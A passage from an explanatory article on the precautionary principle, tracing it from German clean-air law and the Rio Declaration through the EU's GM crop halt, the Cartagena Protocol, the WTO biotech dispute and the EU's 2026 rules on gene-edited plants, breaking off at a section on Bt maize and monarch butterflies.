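# The precautionary principle in the nanotechnology and genetic engineering debates around 2000, and its use in arguments about advanced AI

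## What the precautionary principle says, and which technologies it was applied to

Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm can justify protective action before scientists have established the harm. Governments wrote the principle into environmental agreements in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly with pollution in mind. Around 2000 it became central to the argument over whether to restrict genetic engineering and nanotechnology while their dangers were still unknown. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence later drew on that argument.

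Much of the dispute was about which version of the precautionary principle to accept. People used the term for both a modest point about evidence and a demand that new products stay off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe.

### From German air law to Rio

The principle took legal form in West Germany in the 1970s, when scientists and officials were trying to work out why forests were dying. They suspected air pollution, but the proof was incomplete. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 history by the European Environment Agency, traces the principle to the German Clean Air Act of 1974 and its *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a principle of foresight or precaution.

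German law distinguishes precaution from the prevention of danger, where "danger" means damage that officials can foresee with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), by the German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, the state tries to keep dangers from arising at all, and it may act on plausible or serious signs of a risk without being convinced that the risk is real. Whoever gave rise to the concern must then rebut those signs. In a 1985 report on the Clean Air Act, officials expanded the idea to include research and monitoring to catch hazards early, cleaner production, cooperation between the parties, and a proportionality test, so that prevention would not cost far more than it was likely to save. International versions of the principle kept the provision for acting before full proof but dropped most of the rest of the programme.

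Ministers from the countries around the North Sea took it up next, agreeing in 1987 that protecting the sea might require limiting the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. By 1990 they were promising action "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reproduces both texts. The ministers had in mind substances that were toxic, persistent and liable to build up in living things, so they had evidence of a hazard, though not proof that a given emission caused a given effect. The philosopher Marko Ahteensuu therefore goes a little too far when he cites the 1990 wording as one that seems to need no scientific evidence at all (Ahteensuu (2022), in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*).

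In June 1992 governments extended the idea to the whole environment in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". They are to apply this approach according to their capabilities. The climate and biodiversity conventions of the same year contain similar wording, although the biodiversity convention omits the condition about cost.

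### The Wingspread Statement and the burden of proof

Six years later, in January 1998, a private three-day meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, produced a much more demanding text. The 32 participants included academics, lawyers, a farmer, a trade unionist, a member of Greenpeace and an official of Sweden's chemicals inspectorate. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had caused any damage.

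| | Rio Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted by | Governments at a UN conference | 32 invited participants |
| Harm that counts | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causal links may remain unproven |
| Response | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures, with no condition about cost |
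| Burden of proof | No provision | On the proponent of the activity |

The last row, on the burden of proof, caused the most argument. The burden determines who must produce evidence and who loses if it is missing. Suppose a fish farmer wants to stock genetically engineered salmon, which might escape and harm wild fish. If the authorities bear the burden, they must show that escaped salmon would do damage, and if they cannot, the farmer may go ahead. Under Rio, the farmer can no longer object that nobody has proved any harm. The authorities can act on less evidence but do not have to, and the farmer can still object that the measures cost too much. Under Wingspread, the farmer must provide evidence that the salmon are safe, and a gap in that evidence counts against stocking them.

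Ahteensuu quotes the American philosopher Neil Manson's names for these two effects. Weaker versions are "burden-removing" because they let regulators act on reasonable suspicion instead of having to meet the normal scientific standard. Stronger versions are "burden-adding" because they require people who want to carry on an activity to show, with a high degree of certainty, that it does not lead to the harm. A government can do both at once by lowering its own threshold for stepping in and asking companies for more tests.

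A complete reversal of the burden of proof would require proof that an activity has no harmful consequences. Nobody can provide this, because nobody can test for a harm that no one has thought of. As Ahteensuu points out, a company can at most show the absence of the particular harms that a risk assessment has identified. A workable rule therefore has to specify which harms to test for and how much testing is enough, and the Wingspread participants specified neither. They also left open who should pay. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, note that the central sentence of the Wingspread statement calls for precautionary measures without naming anyone who has to take them.

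The burden of proof also depends on which statistical errors researchers try hardest to avoid. A test of a product can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and in a study of a given size, researchers who guard more strictly against false alarms will miss more dangers. By convention, scientists guard mainly against false alarms, which suits the search for truth but leaves the burden on whoever suspects harm. Shifting that burden in practice means accepting that regulators will sometimes restrict a harmless product.

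### How bad, how certain, and what to do

Because the principle has so many wordings, philosophers looked for a common structure. Manson found one in 2002, and Turner and Hartzell set it out and apply it. Every version has a damage condition (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence must connect the activity to the harm) and a remedy (what response follows). Per Sandin, a Swedish philosopher, had published a similar scheme in 1999, with a separate element for whether action is compulsory or merely allowed. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues use this scheme to defend the principle in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002). They concede that the principle is poorly defined, and treat the elements as a list of what a legislator must settle before anyone can apply it.

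The knowledge condition causes the most trouble. At one extreme, the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies the remedy. Manson called this the "catastrophe principle" and objected that precautions might also end in catastrophe, an early form of the charge that the principle defeats itself. At the other extreme, a regulator must have so much evidence of a threat that the principle no longer applies to uncertain cases, the only ones where it is needed. Turner and Hartzell doubt that any wording can be both precise and plausible. Sandin and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest stating the required level of proof in words, as Sweden did in a 1985 chemicals law that required a "reasonable scientific foundation" before precautions could begin. Such phrases are vague, but courts routinely interpret equally vague ones. This defence is fair, but it leaves much of the decision to whoever interprets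 the phrase.

Remedies vary just as widely. The fish farmer could decide not to stock salmon, strengthen the nets to make escape less likely, keep fewer fish so that an escape does less damage, or set money aside for repairs. Turner and Hartzell see a tension here, because choosing the most effective precaution requires understanding the causes of the harm, and the principle is meant for cases where nobody understands them. This is a real difficulty for nets and stocking limits, but hardly for abstention, which prevents the harm whatever its cause. That may be part of why campaigners who faced a poorly understood technology so often called for a moratorium, a halt meant to last until a stated condition is met.

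Most of the literature sorts these versions into weak and strong. Under a weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction, while under a strong version, an activity must wait or stop until its proponent shows that it is safe. Rio is the standard example of a weak version and Wingspread of a strong one, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts them in much the same way.

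Writers distinguish strong from weak versions of the principle in different ways. Ahteensuu found at least four tests in use: whether precaution needs any scientific evidence, who bears the burden of proof, whether precaution is compulsory, and whether its costs count. Julian Morris, a critic of the principle, defined the strong version as "take no action unless you are certain that it will do no harm". Edward Soule called a version strong if it required regulators to consider environmental risk in isolation from possible benefits. A law that made companies prove a product safe but also let regulators weigh its benefits could be strong by one of these tests and weak by another.

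Sandin and colleagues go further and deny that Rio is a milder form of Wingspread, because Rio restricts the arguments people may use, while Wingspread prescribes what they should do. A government that does nothing about a suspected hazard and gives expense as its reason therefore does not violate Rio's Principle 15.

Some officials took the strong version literally. Helge Torgersen and Franz Seifert, whose study Ahteensuu quotes, found that Austrian administrators wanted evidence that genetically modified plants were safe, while administrators elsewhere were content with no evidence of risk. The responsible Austrian minister demanded in a television interview that any risk be ruled out. The United States also had precautionary laws. The European Environment Agency lists some that did not use the word, including the Delaney Clause, which kept substances that cause cancer in animals out of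 human food.

### The European Commission's guidelines of 2000

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, issued the fullest official statement of the period, a Communication, on 2 February 2000. The EU's founding treaty required environmental policy to rest on the precautionary principle but did not define it, and in April 1999 the member governments had asked the Commission for clear guidelines. The EU also faced pressure from the United States, which had repeatedly accused it of using precaution as backdoor protectionism, according to edie's news report *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*. The Communication was guidance and did not change any law.

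Under the guidelines, officials may use the principle only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect of a product, process or phenomenon, and scientists have evaluated it as completely as they can but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. This excludes bare conjecture, as well as risks that scientists can already measure, which ordinary regulation covers. The European Commission also distinguished the principle from the caution that scientists build into their own work, such as the safety margin in a recommended daily limit for a food additive. The principle applies when those methods are not enough, and politicians decide whether to use it. They should listen even to a minority of scientists, provided it is credible.

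What politicians then do is open. The Commission called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility", and it wrote that "the decision to do nothing may be a response in its own right". Between inaction and a ban lie cheaper options, such as paying for research or warning the public. If a government does decide on measures, they have to meet six conditions:

- They are proportional to the level of protection the government has chosen, and do not aim at zero risk. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another.
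- They do not discriminate. Comparable situations get comparable treatment, wherever a product comes from.
- They are consistent with what the government already does in similar fields where the scientific data are complete.
- They follow a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term. This includes an economic analysis where one is feasible, but public health carries more weight than economic considerations.
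- They remain open to review. A measure lasts as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk too high to impose on society, so its life depends on the progress of research and not on a calendar.
- They can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

In discussing the last condition, the Commission took a middle course on the burden of proof. European law already reversed the burden for drugs, pesticides and food additives by treating them as hazardous until the business that wants to sell them has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For products that need no prior approval, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission wrote that a particular measure could shift that burden to the producer, but that "such an obligation cannot be systematically entertained as a general principle".

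By the usual labels, the Communication sets out a weak version of the principle overall and a strong one for certain classes of product. Environmental groups were angry that producers would not automatically bear the burden of proof, edie reported. Greenpeace and others also objected to requiring a risk assessment before action, arguing that slow assessments had already hampered Europe's control of chemicals. The American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels welcomed the document.

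The guidelines constrained the procedure more than the result. The result depends on the "chosen level of protection", which is a political choice. Two governments could follow each step in good faith, read the same studies and reach opposite decisions about the same seed. The European courts were unlikely to correct either of them, because they would overturn such a decision only for a manifest error or an abuse of power.

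### The technologies in dispute

Several developments intensified the argument around 2000. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, "mad cow disease") had damaged trust in official reassurances about food. CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* reports that Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, cited the disease when she presented the guidelines to the European Parliament. The first large harvests of genetically modified crops had come in the second half of the 1990s, and the United States was preparing a national nanotechnology programme. Campaigners could also organise across borders over the early internet, and the European Commission thought that advances in communications had made the public more sensitive to new risks before science could explain them.

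A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes scientists have changed using laboratory techniques. GM crops were the most pressing case because they were already being grown and eaten, and because pollen and seed can carry new genes beyond the farm. They also exposed a gap in the Wingspread wording, which protects both health and the environment. Supporters argued that the crops would relieve hunger, while opponents feared lasting ecological damage. Turner and Hartzell observe that if both sides were right, taking precautions for the environment would come at the expense of human health. In the international biosafety treaty that governments concluded in January 2000, the term for such a plant is "living modified organism".

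The laboratory methods behind GM crops also raised the prospect of deliberately changing human genes. Changes to a patient's lung or blood cells are not normally inherited, but changes to eggs, sperm or an early embryo can pass to every later generation. A mistake would then affect people who had no say in the decision. People invoked the precautionary principle in this debate before there was any product to regulate.

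Nanotechnology was harder to discuss because the word had two meanings. The older meaning was building products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines, an idea that the physicist Richard Feynman sketched and the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed. In 2000 this molecular nanotechnology existed only in theory. The newer meaning covered almost any work with very small structures. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, covered matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, the large majority of the initiative's support went to research outside his programme. Much of the new field concerned nanomaterials, ordinary substances in the form of minute particles, tubes or films, and some of these were already on sale.

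Nanomaterials and molecular nanotechnology carried quite different risks. The worry about nanomaterials was that very small particles might be toxic to wildlife or to people who breathed them in. Laboratories could test for that, and regulators could limit exposure in the meantime. The fear about molecular nanotechnology was that replicators, machines able to copy themselves, might escape and consume living matter, a disaster known as "grey goo". This harm was potentially far worse, but there was no machine to test, and the possible responses were to set rules for future designs or never to build them. In Manson's terms, the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy all differed.

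Public debate confused two meanings of "nanotechnology". The Foresight Institute's *From Nanotech to Zettatech* describes researchers settling on the broad, current meaning while the public's main fears still came from the older one, molecular machines. As a result, according to the Foresight Institute's *Rename Feynman/Drexler nanotech to mechutech*, people associated the "promises and perils" of molecular machines with nanoscale materials. People also saw nanomaterials in shops and assumed that molecular machines were equally advanced.

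Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blamed the confusion between self-replicating machines and nanoparticles on a coalition of scientists who had used the appeal of Feynman's vision to win funding, then disowned it for fear of public alarm. Drexler was not neutral, since the money had gone to others, but the confusion is well documented. In Britain, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to headlines about self-replicating robots turning the planet into grey goo, as a member of the Royal Society's working group on nanotechnology recalled in Physics World. The group's report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society, 2004), called for immediate research on a much smaller and nearer-term concern, the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. Confusing the two could lead someone applying the precautionary principle to halt a sunscreen ingredient out of fear of replicators,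 or to dismiss a question about lung damage as science fiction.

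## Europe's halt on new GM crops, the biosafety treaty and the trade ruling

The European Union approved no new GM products between October 1998 and 2004, although its law still provided for approvals. During the halt, governments negotiated a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, and the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Officials now had to apply the precautionary principle to specific plants that companies wanted to sell.

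### How approvals stopped without a ban

From 1990, a company that wanted to release or sell a genetically modified organism in the EU needed permission under a law called Directive 90/220. A 1997 regulation extended the requirement to foods made from GM crops, including starch with no DNA left in it. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, describes the route an application took:

1. The company applied to the authorities of the country where it first wanted to grow or sell the product, and they wrote an initial assessment.
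2. Other member states and the European Commission could object. If they could not settle their differences, the Commission consulted an EU scientific committee and drafted a decision.
3. National representatives voted on the draft by weighted vote. If they failed to reach the required majority, ministers had three months to decide, and after that the Commission could adopt the decision alone.
4. The national authority gave the company its written consent.

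The law set no time limit for the whole procedure, and applications stalled at various stages. Several governments kept asking applicants for more information. Many companies volunteered to meet some requirements of a new law before it took effect, then had to submit updated applications for reassessment once it did. Some products passed every European stage, but the national authority withheld its final consent.

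At a meeting of environment ministers on 24 and 25 June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would work to suspend all new approvals for growing or selling GM crops. They wanted full rules on labelling GM products and on traceability, the record-keeping that lets officials follow a product through the supply chain. Nine governments, including Denmark, also asked the Commission to draft a law on liability for damage caused by GM organisms.

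The declaration called for a moratorium in the strict sense, because it stated the condition for ending the halt. That condition was a change in the law, so no study or test result would have satisfied it. Labels and records allow shoppers to avoid a crop and officials to withdraw it if harm appears later. They limit the damage from a wrong decision, but they do not make the crop safer or show whether the decision was wrong.

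The five governments could not have stopped approvals if the Commission had used its power to adopt a decision when ministers were deadlocked. Under a safeguard clause, a government could also provisionally ban a product the EU had already approved if new information, or a fresh look at old information, gave it grounds to suspect a danger. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg imposed nine such bans. The Commission and its scientific committees reviewed the bans and found none of them justified. The governments kept them, and the Commission did not start legal proceedings.

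EU officials rejected the word "moratorium" for the halt. Nobody had formally adopted the halt, so nobody had to show that it met the Commission's own guidelines of February 2000.

### Directive 2001/18 and the return of approvals

The EU's main legislative response was Directive 2001/18, adopted in March 2001, which replaced the 1990 law in October 2002. Authorities must observe the precautionary principle when they assess a product, and may approve it only if they conclude, after a risk assessment, that it poses no risk to health or the environment. European law therefore put the burden of proof for these products on the applicant. The directive also requires a plan for monitoring a product's environmental effects after its release, and kept the safeguard clause for national bans.

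It did not fully meet the demand of June 1999. Two regulations of 22 September 2003 set the detailed rules on labelling, traceability and GM food. Approvals resumed in 2004.

By then the United States and its partners had begun their WTO case, so the timing alone doesn't show why the halt ended. But Wüger reports that after approvals resumed, ministers still regularly failed to reach a majority for or against a product, and the Commission issued every approval itself. The new rules had evidently not won over enough governments, but the Commission had become willing to approve products without a majority.

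### The fight over precaution in the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety supplements the UN's 1992 biodiversity convention. It governs the movement of living modified organisms between countries, many of which had no law of their own to cover it. Governments began drafting the protocol in 1996 and planned to finish in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999.

By then the negotiators had formed blocs. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay made up the Miami Group, whose members exported GM soya, canola and maize. Most developing countries belonged to the Like-Minded Group. The EU and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe each negotiated as a bloc, while Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland formed a Compromise Group. The United States was not a party to the biodiversity convention because its Senate had not ratified it, but Multinational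 Monitor's *Biosafety Truce Reached* describes the country as a major player that worked through the rest of the Miami Group, especially Canada.

The Cartagena meeting failed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that follows UN environmental talks, reported on it in *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety* (1999). On the last night, the EU offered a package deal, and every other bloc except the Miami Group accepted it. The main disputes concerned trade and bulk commodities such as grain. One delegate objected that the precautionary principle was hard to apply because international law did not define it. Another warned that subjective interpretations could restrict trade and do economic harm. Some delegates replied that the whole protocol was an expression of the principle.

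When talks resumed in Montreal in January 2000, negotiators argued largely about where in the treaty the precautionary principle should appear. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000) records that the Miami Group accepted references to it in the preamble, the statement of objectives and an annex on risk assessment, and thought these were enough. The other four blocs also wanted it in the article on import decisions. The placement mattered because a country that refused a shipment could rely on an operative article to defend that refusal, while a preamble would only help to interpret the rest of the treaty.

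Negotiators then went through the proposed article line by line. They could not agree on what basis a country might prohibit an import or how solid the scientific grounds had to be, and the chair put forward two alternative wordings. They agreed to drop a passage about reviewing an import decision when more scientific information became available. The protocol deals with review in a separate article.

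Protesters outside the building chanted "Shame on the Miami Group" on the last evening, according to the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation from the global South. Ministers had still not agreed on precaution or on the treaty's relationship to trade law. They adopted the protocol at 4:50 in the morning on 29 January, and its article on import decisions included precaution. The exporters had secured a less demanding procedure for grain. Commodities mattered most to the exporters because they made up the bulk of their GM exports, according to SUNS (2000), a trade news bulletin. Agence Europe's *European Commission very pleased about Montreal results* (2000) reported that the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, called the result "a historic moment and a breakthrough".

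### One shipment of seed

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2000) sets a timetable for the first shipment of any living modified organism that will be released into the importing country's environment, such as GM maize seed that farmers there will plant.

The exporting country must notify the importing country's authority in writing, or require the exporting company to do so, and must make the company legally responsible for the accuracy of the information. The authority has 90 days from receiving the notification to acknowledge it. In its reply, the authority confirms the date of receipt, indicates whether the notification appears complete, and says whether it will follow its own national procedure or the protocol's. Within the same 90 days, it must also tell the company whether to wait for written consent or whether the shipment may go ahead after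 at least 90 days even if no written consent has followed.

If the authority requires written consent, it has 270 days from receipt of the notification, until 26 November, to respond. It can approve the seed, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also extend the deadline by a stated period or ask for more information, and days spent waiting for that information do not count toward the 270. If it requests a study of whether the maize crosses with wild relatives, and the company takes 100 days to supply it, the deadline moves to 6 March of the following year. The authority must give reasons for any decision other than unconditional approval.

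If the importing country doesn't reply by either deadline, the company still may not ship the seed, because the protocol states at each stage that a failure to reply does not imply consent. An understaffed ministry therefore keeps its right to decide even if it misses a deadline, and the exporter has to wait.

Under Article 10.6, a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm to biodiversity, taking human health into account, "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate" to avoid or minimise the harm. The authority could therefore refuse the maize because nobody knows how readily it crosses with local plants, or approve it on condition that farmers keep it away from those plants. It does not have to do either, so this is a weak version of the principle, which removes the burden of proving harm before acting.

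The protocol cites Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration as its basis, but Article 10.6 gives governments more discretion, because it does not require the possible harm to be serious or irreversible and does not mention cost. The importing country's decision must still comply with the protocol's article on risk assessment.

This timetable does not apply when the same maize is shipped as grain for food, animal feed or processing. A government that approves such a crop at home must report the decision to an information exchange, the Biosafety Clearing-House, within 15 days. Other countries then decide on imports under their own laws, a similar clause on scientific uncertainty applies, and exporters label the cargo as one that "may contain" living modified organisms. The distinction depends on the buyer's intended use, although a viable kernel will grow if someone plants it.

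### What the treaty left open on trade

WTO members had already agreed on when they could restrict imports to protect health. A country that refused GM seed under Article 10.6 might therefore comply with the protocol and still break a trade agreement. An early draft of the protocol contained an article on how it related to other treaties. Most delegates rejected that article because it would have placed the protocol below trade agreements. The chair of the working group replaced it with three clauses in the preamble, with wording from a 1998 convention on hazardous chemicals.

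One clause describes trade and environment agreements as "mutually supportive". Another rules out reading the protocol as "a change in the rights and obligations of a Party" under existing agreements. The last adds that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol" to other treaties. An exporter challenging a refusal could cite the second clause, and the importing country could cite the last. The negotiators had agreed on wording that every bloc could sign, leaving a later tribunal to resolve the conflict.

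### The case at the World Trade Organization

On 13 May 2003, the United States and Canada requested consultations with the EU, the first step in a WTO dispute. Argentina brought a parallel complaint. All three had belonged to the Miami Group. They challenged the general halt, the separate delays to 27 products, and the nine national bans.

The case was decided mainly under the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers trade restrictions that protect human, animal or plant health. Article 5.1 requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows them to act provisionally on the "available pertinent information" while they look for more. The WTO's appeal judges had already found that Article 5.7 reflects the precautionary principle. A separate provision requires governments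 to complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

The EU denied that any moratorium existed. It conceded that approvals had slowed, but argued that requests for information and the drafting of better laws were legitimate reasons for the delay. It also argued that the panel should not rule on a halt that had since ended. The WTO's panel of three experts rejected these arguments in *European Communities*, published on 29 September 2006. Nobody appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report on 21 November.

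The panel found that a general halt had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. According to an official summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel called the halt "de facto" because no one had formally adopted it, and attributed it to acts and omissions by the five governments, the Commission or both. The panel found that the halt had caused undue delay. It also examined the products one by one and found undue delay in 24 of the 27 procedures.

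The panel viewed the halt as a decision about how to run the approval procedure, not as a health measure. Article 5.1 applies only to health measures, so the panel did not ask whether the EU had a scientific basis for stopping all approvals. Before the panel published its report, Wüger had pointed out that if the halt counted as a health measure, the EU would have had to produce a risk assessment covering GM products as a group. The panel would then have come close to ruling on whether GM crops in general were dangerous. The trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho questioned the panel's distinction in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law. He noted that the panel had accepted the EU's approval law as a health measure, and that the halt could be seen as simply an application of that law.

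The national bans did count as health measures, so the panel examined their scientific basis. It found that none of the bans was based on the kind of risk assessment that Article 5.1 requires. The six governments could not rely on Article 5.7, which applies only when there is too little evidence for a risk assessment, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the same products.

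This part of the ruling matters most for the precautionary principle. The panel read Article 5.7 as applying when the evidence is too thin for a risk assessment. Scientists can have enough evidence to assess a risk and still be uncertain about the answer, and in that case a government cannot justify a ban by uncertainty alone. If it doubts an existing assessment, it must produce another one that supports the ban.

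### What the panel declined to decide

The EU had asked the panel to take the precautionary principle into account, both as a rule of international law and as part of the Cartagena Protocol. The panel did not decide whether the principle was a general principle of law, an issue it considered "complex" and "unsettled" and did not think it needed to resolve. It also declined to apply the protocol, because none of the three complainants was a party to it.

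According to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a trade-law blog's summary of the interim report, the panel also said it had not examined whether GM products were safe or whether they were "like" conventional ones. It said it had not questioned the EU's right to require approval before sale, or considered whether the EU's product-by-product system complied with WTO law.

The refusal to apply the protocol left the conflict in the preamble unresolved. It also gave exporting countries an advantage, because they could prevent an importing country from invoking the protocol in a WTO dispute with them by not joining it. Critics quoted in *WTO GM ruling threatens precautionary approach* (2006), on the website of GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, saw this as a warning to poor countries that had joined the protocol but had not yet written their own rules.

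### Protectionism exposed, or a procedural loss?

American officials, who had long complained of protectionism, treated the ruling as vindication. The Office of the United States Trade Representative wrote in *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006) that the EU had presented no scientific or regulatory justification for the halt, and it demanded decisions based on scientific evidence, "not politics". The halt had shut most American maize out of Europe, and American officials also feared that other countries would copy it. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the halt had contributed to restrictions in some developing countries.

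Opponents of GM crops saw the result as a loss on procedure. The Oakland Institute, an American think tank, stressed that the complainants had not challenged the EU's biosafety law. Countries therefore kept the right to adopt strict rules, and even to ban individual products, if they carried out proper risk assessments. In an ASIL commentary, Cho likewise describes the findings as mainly narrow and procedural, and doubts whether three years of litigation had been worthwhile. The EU had already resumed approvals, so it thought the ruling would have no practical effect.

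The procedural reading is the better one for the general halt. The panel condemned the delay but did not decide whether a properly adopted moratorium, based on a risk assessment, would have been lawful. Undue delay is also a different charge from protectionism. The halt applied to every pending application, and the ministers behind it had asked for labelling and record-keeping rules that would bind European producers too. The suspicion of protectionism was still understandable, because the halt was expensive for American exporters and cost Europe little, as its farmers grew few GM crops.

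The procedural reading fits the national bans less well. The six governments lost because they had no risk assessment to counter the favourable opinions of the EU's scientists, and they could not have fixed that by working faster or completing paperwork. On the bans, the American complaint that politics had overridden the evidence was largely justified, although the panel did not inquire into motives.

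The dispute continued after the ruling, and in February 2008 the EU was still reporting progress in technical talks with the three complainants (WTO 2008). EU law now lets member states restrict or prohibit the cultivation of GM crops on their own territory. In a 2026 regulation, legislators gave a political rather than scientific reason for this, citing the issue's "strong national, regional and local dimensions".

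### The 2026 regulation on new genomic techniques

Since 2001, scientists have developed ways to change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding anything from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with these newer methods fell under the existing GMO legislation. A 2021 Commission study concluded that the legislation was unfit for these plants and found its requirements disproportionate given the existing safety evidence. The study also noted that laboratories sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally, which makes the rules hard to enforce.

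On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved new rules for plants made with certain new genomic techniques (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). The regulation, European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which alters DNA at chosen locations, and by cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material that breeders could have introduced by crossing. Plants with genes from species they cannot cross with remain under the old rules. The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories.

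| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding | All others made with the covered techniques |
| Before release | Authorities check the plant against a list of criteria | Authorities assess the risks and decide whether to permit it |
| GM labelling | Seed and other planting material only | Full GM labelling and traceability |
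| Monitoring plan | None under GM law | Required, unless authorities waive it |
| National bans on growing it | None under GM law | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The criteria for category 1 concern the size and number of genetic changes. In targeted mutagenesis, a developer may substitute or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, at any one place, and may delete any number. No stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain more than three such changes. Developers using cisgenesis may insert longer sequences from the breeders' gene pool, generally only if these do not interrupt one of the plant's own genes. A plant may have at most 20 changes per set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may have up to 120.

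A plant that meets these limits still falls into category 2 if its developer intended it to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticidal substance. Legislators were concerned about resistant weeds, heavier herbicide use and harm to pollinators. Herbicide tolerance and insecticide production were the two most common traits in the first generation of GM crops, so the regulation still strictly controls the plants that started the European dispute.

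Category 1 plants are exempt from all EU rules on GMOs. Ordinary seed and food law, including its emergency powers, still applies to them. If their composition has changed significantly, they also need a risk assessment under the rules on novel foods. Developers must obtain a declaration of category 1 status before the first field trial or sale. For a field trial, national authorities have 30 working days to report on a request. The Commission and other governments then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the national authorities decide within 10 working days. In the 1990s, the law set no time limit for the whole procedure.

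According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, all these plants remain under the existing GMO rules.

Supporters argue that the regulation keeps precaution where it is justified. Article 1 commits the EU to a high level of protection "in accordance with the precautionary principle", and category 2 plants keep their risk assessments. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reproduces a statement in which Parliament described a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how they were made. Jessica Polfjärd, the member who steered the law through Parliament, called the techniques safe and science-based, and expected them to produce hardier crops that need fewer pesticides. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European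 Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, welcomed a "landmark decision".

In a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents of the exemption accused Parliament of having "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders" and of abolishing their minimum rights. Under the exemption, category 1 food will carry no GM label, though labelling was among the demands that had held up approvals in 1999. The parliaments of Cyprus and Hungary also objected, arguing that the decision belonged to the member states.

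The dispute over precaution is about what a developer has to prove. Under Directive 2001/18, a developer must persuade the authorities that a plant is safe. For category 1 plants, the developer still has the burden of proof, but must show that the plant resembles one that conventional breeding could have produced, rather than that it is safe. The regulation states that this check "does not involve any risk assessment".

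Whether that is precautionary enough depends on how far similar DNA implies similar risk. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, because changing a single nucleotide can alter a plant considerably. But conventional breeding can produce the same change, and the EU has never required a GM-style risk assessment for that. Anyone who wants one for the edited plant needs either to explain why editing adds a danger of its own or to accept similar checks on conventional breeding. The better argument for caution is that editing is quicker than crossing and lets developers combine many changes that breeders would seldom have brought together in one plant, even though each could have arisen without editing.

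The legislators called for close monitoring of the plants' effects on health and the environment because the techniques are new, and they gave the Commission power to adjust the category 1 limits as scientific knowledge advances. Between three and seven years after the first decision on a plant, the Commission must report on how the regulation is working, so the first report cannot appear before July 2031.

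## Monarch butterflies, StarLink maize and the British farm trials

While governments debated the uncertain risks of GM crops, some researchers studied them in the field. Entomologists investigated whether insect-resistant maize was poisoning monarch butterflies, and British ecologists counted weeds and insects in GM and conventional crops. American health officials also investigated possible allergic reactions to StarLink, a maize variety approved only for animals, after it was found in taco shells.

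### The caterpillar experiment

Bt maize carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* for a protein that kills certain caterpillars, especially those of the European corn borer, a major pest. Many varieties also make the protein in their pollen, some of which the wind carries onto milkweed, the only food of monarch caterpillars. Monarchs belong to the same order of insects as the corn borer.

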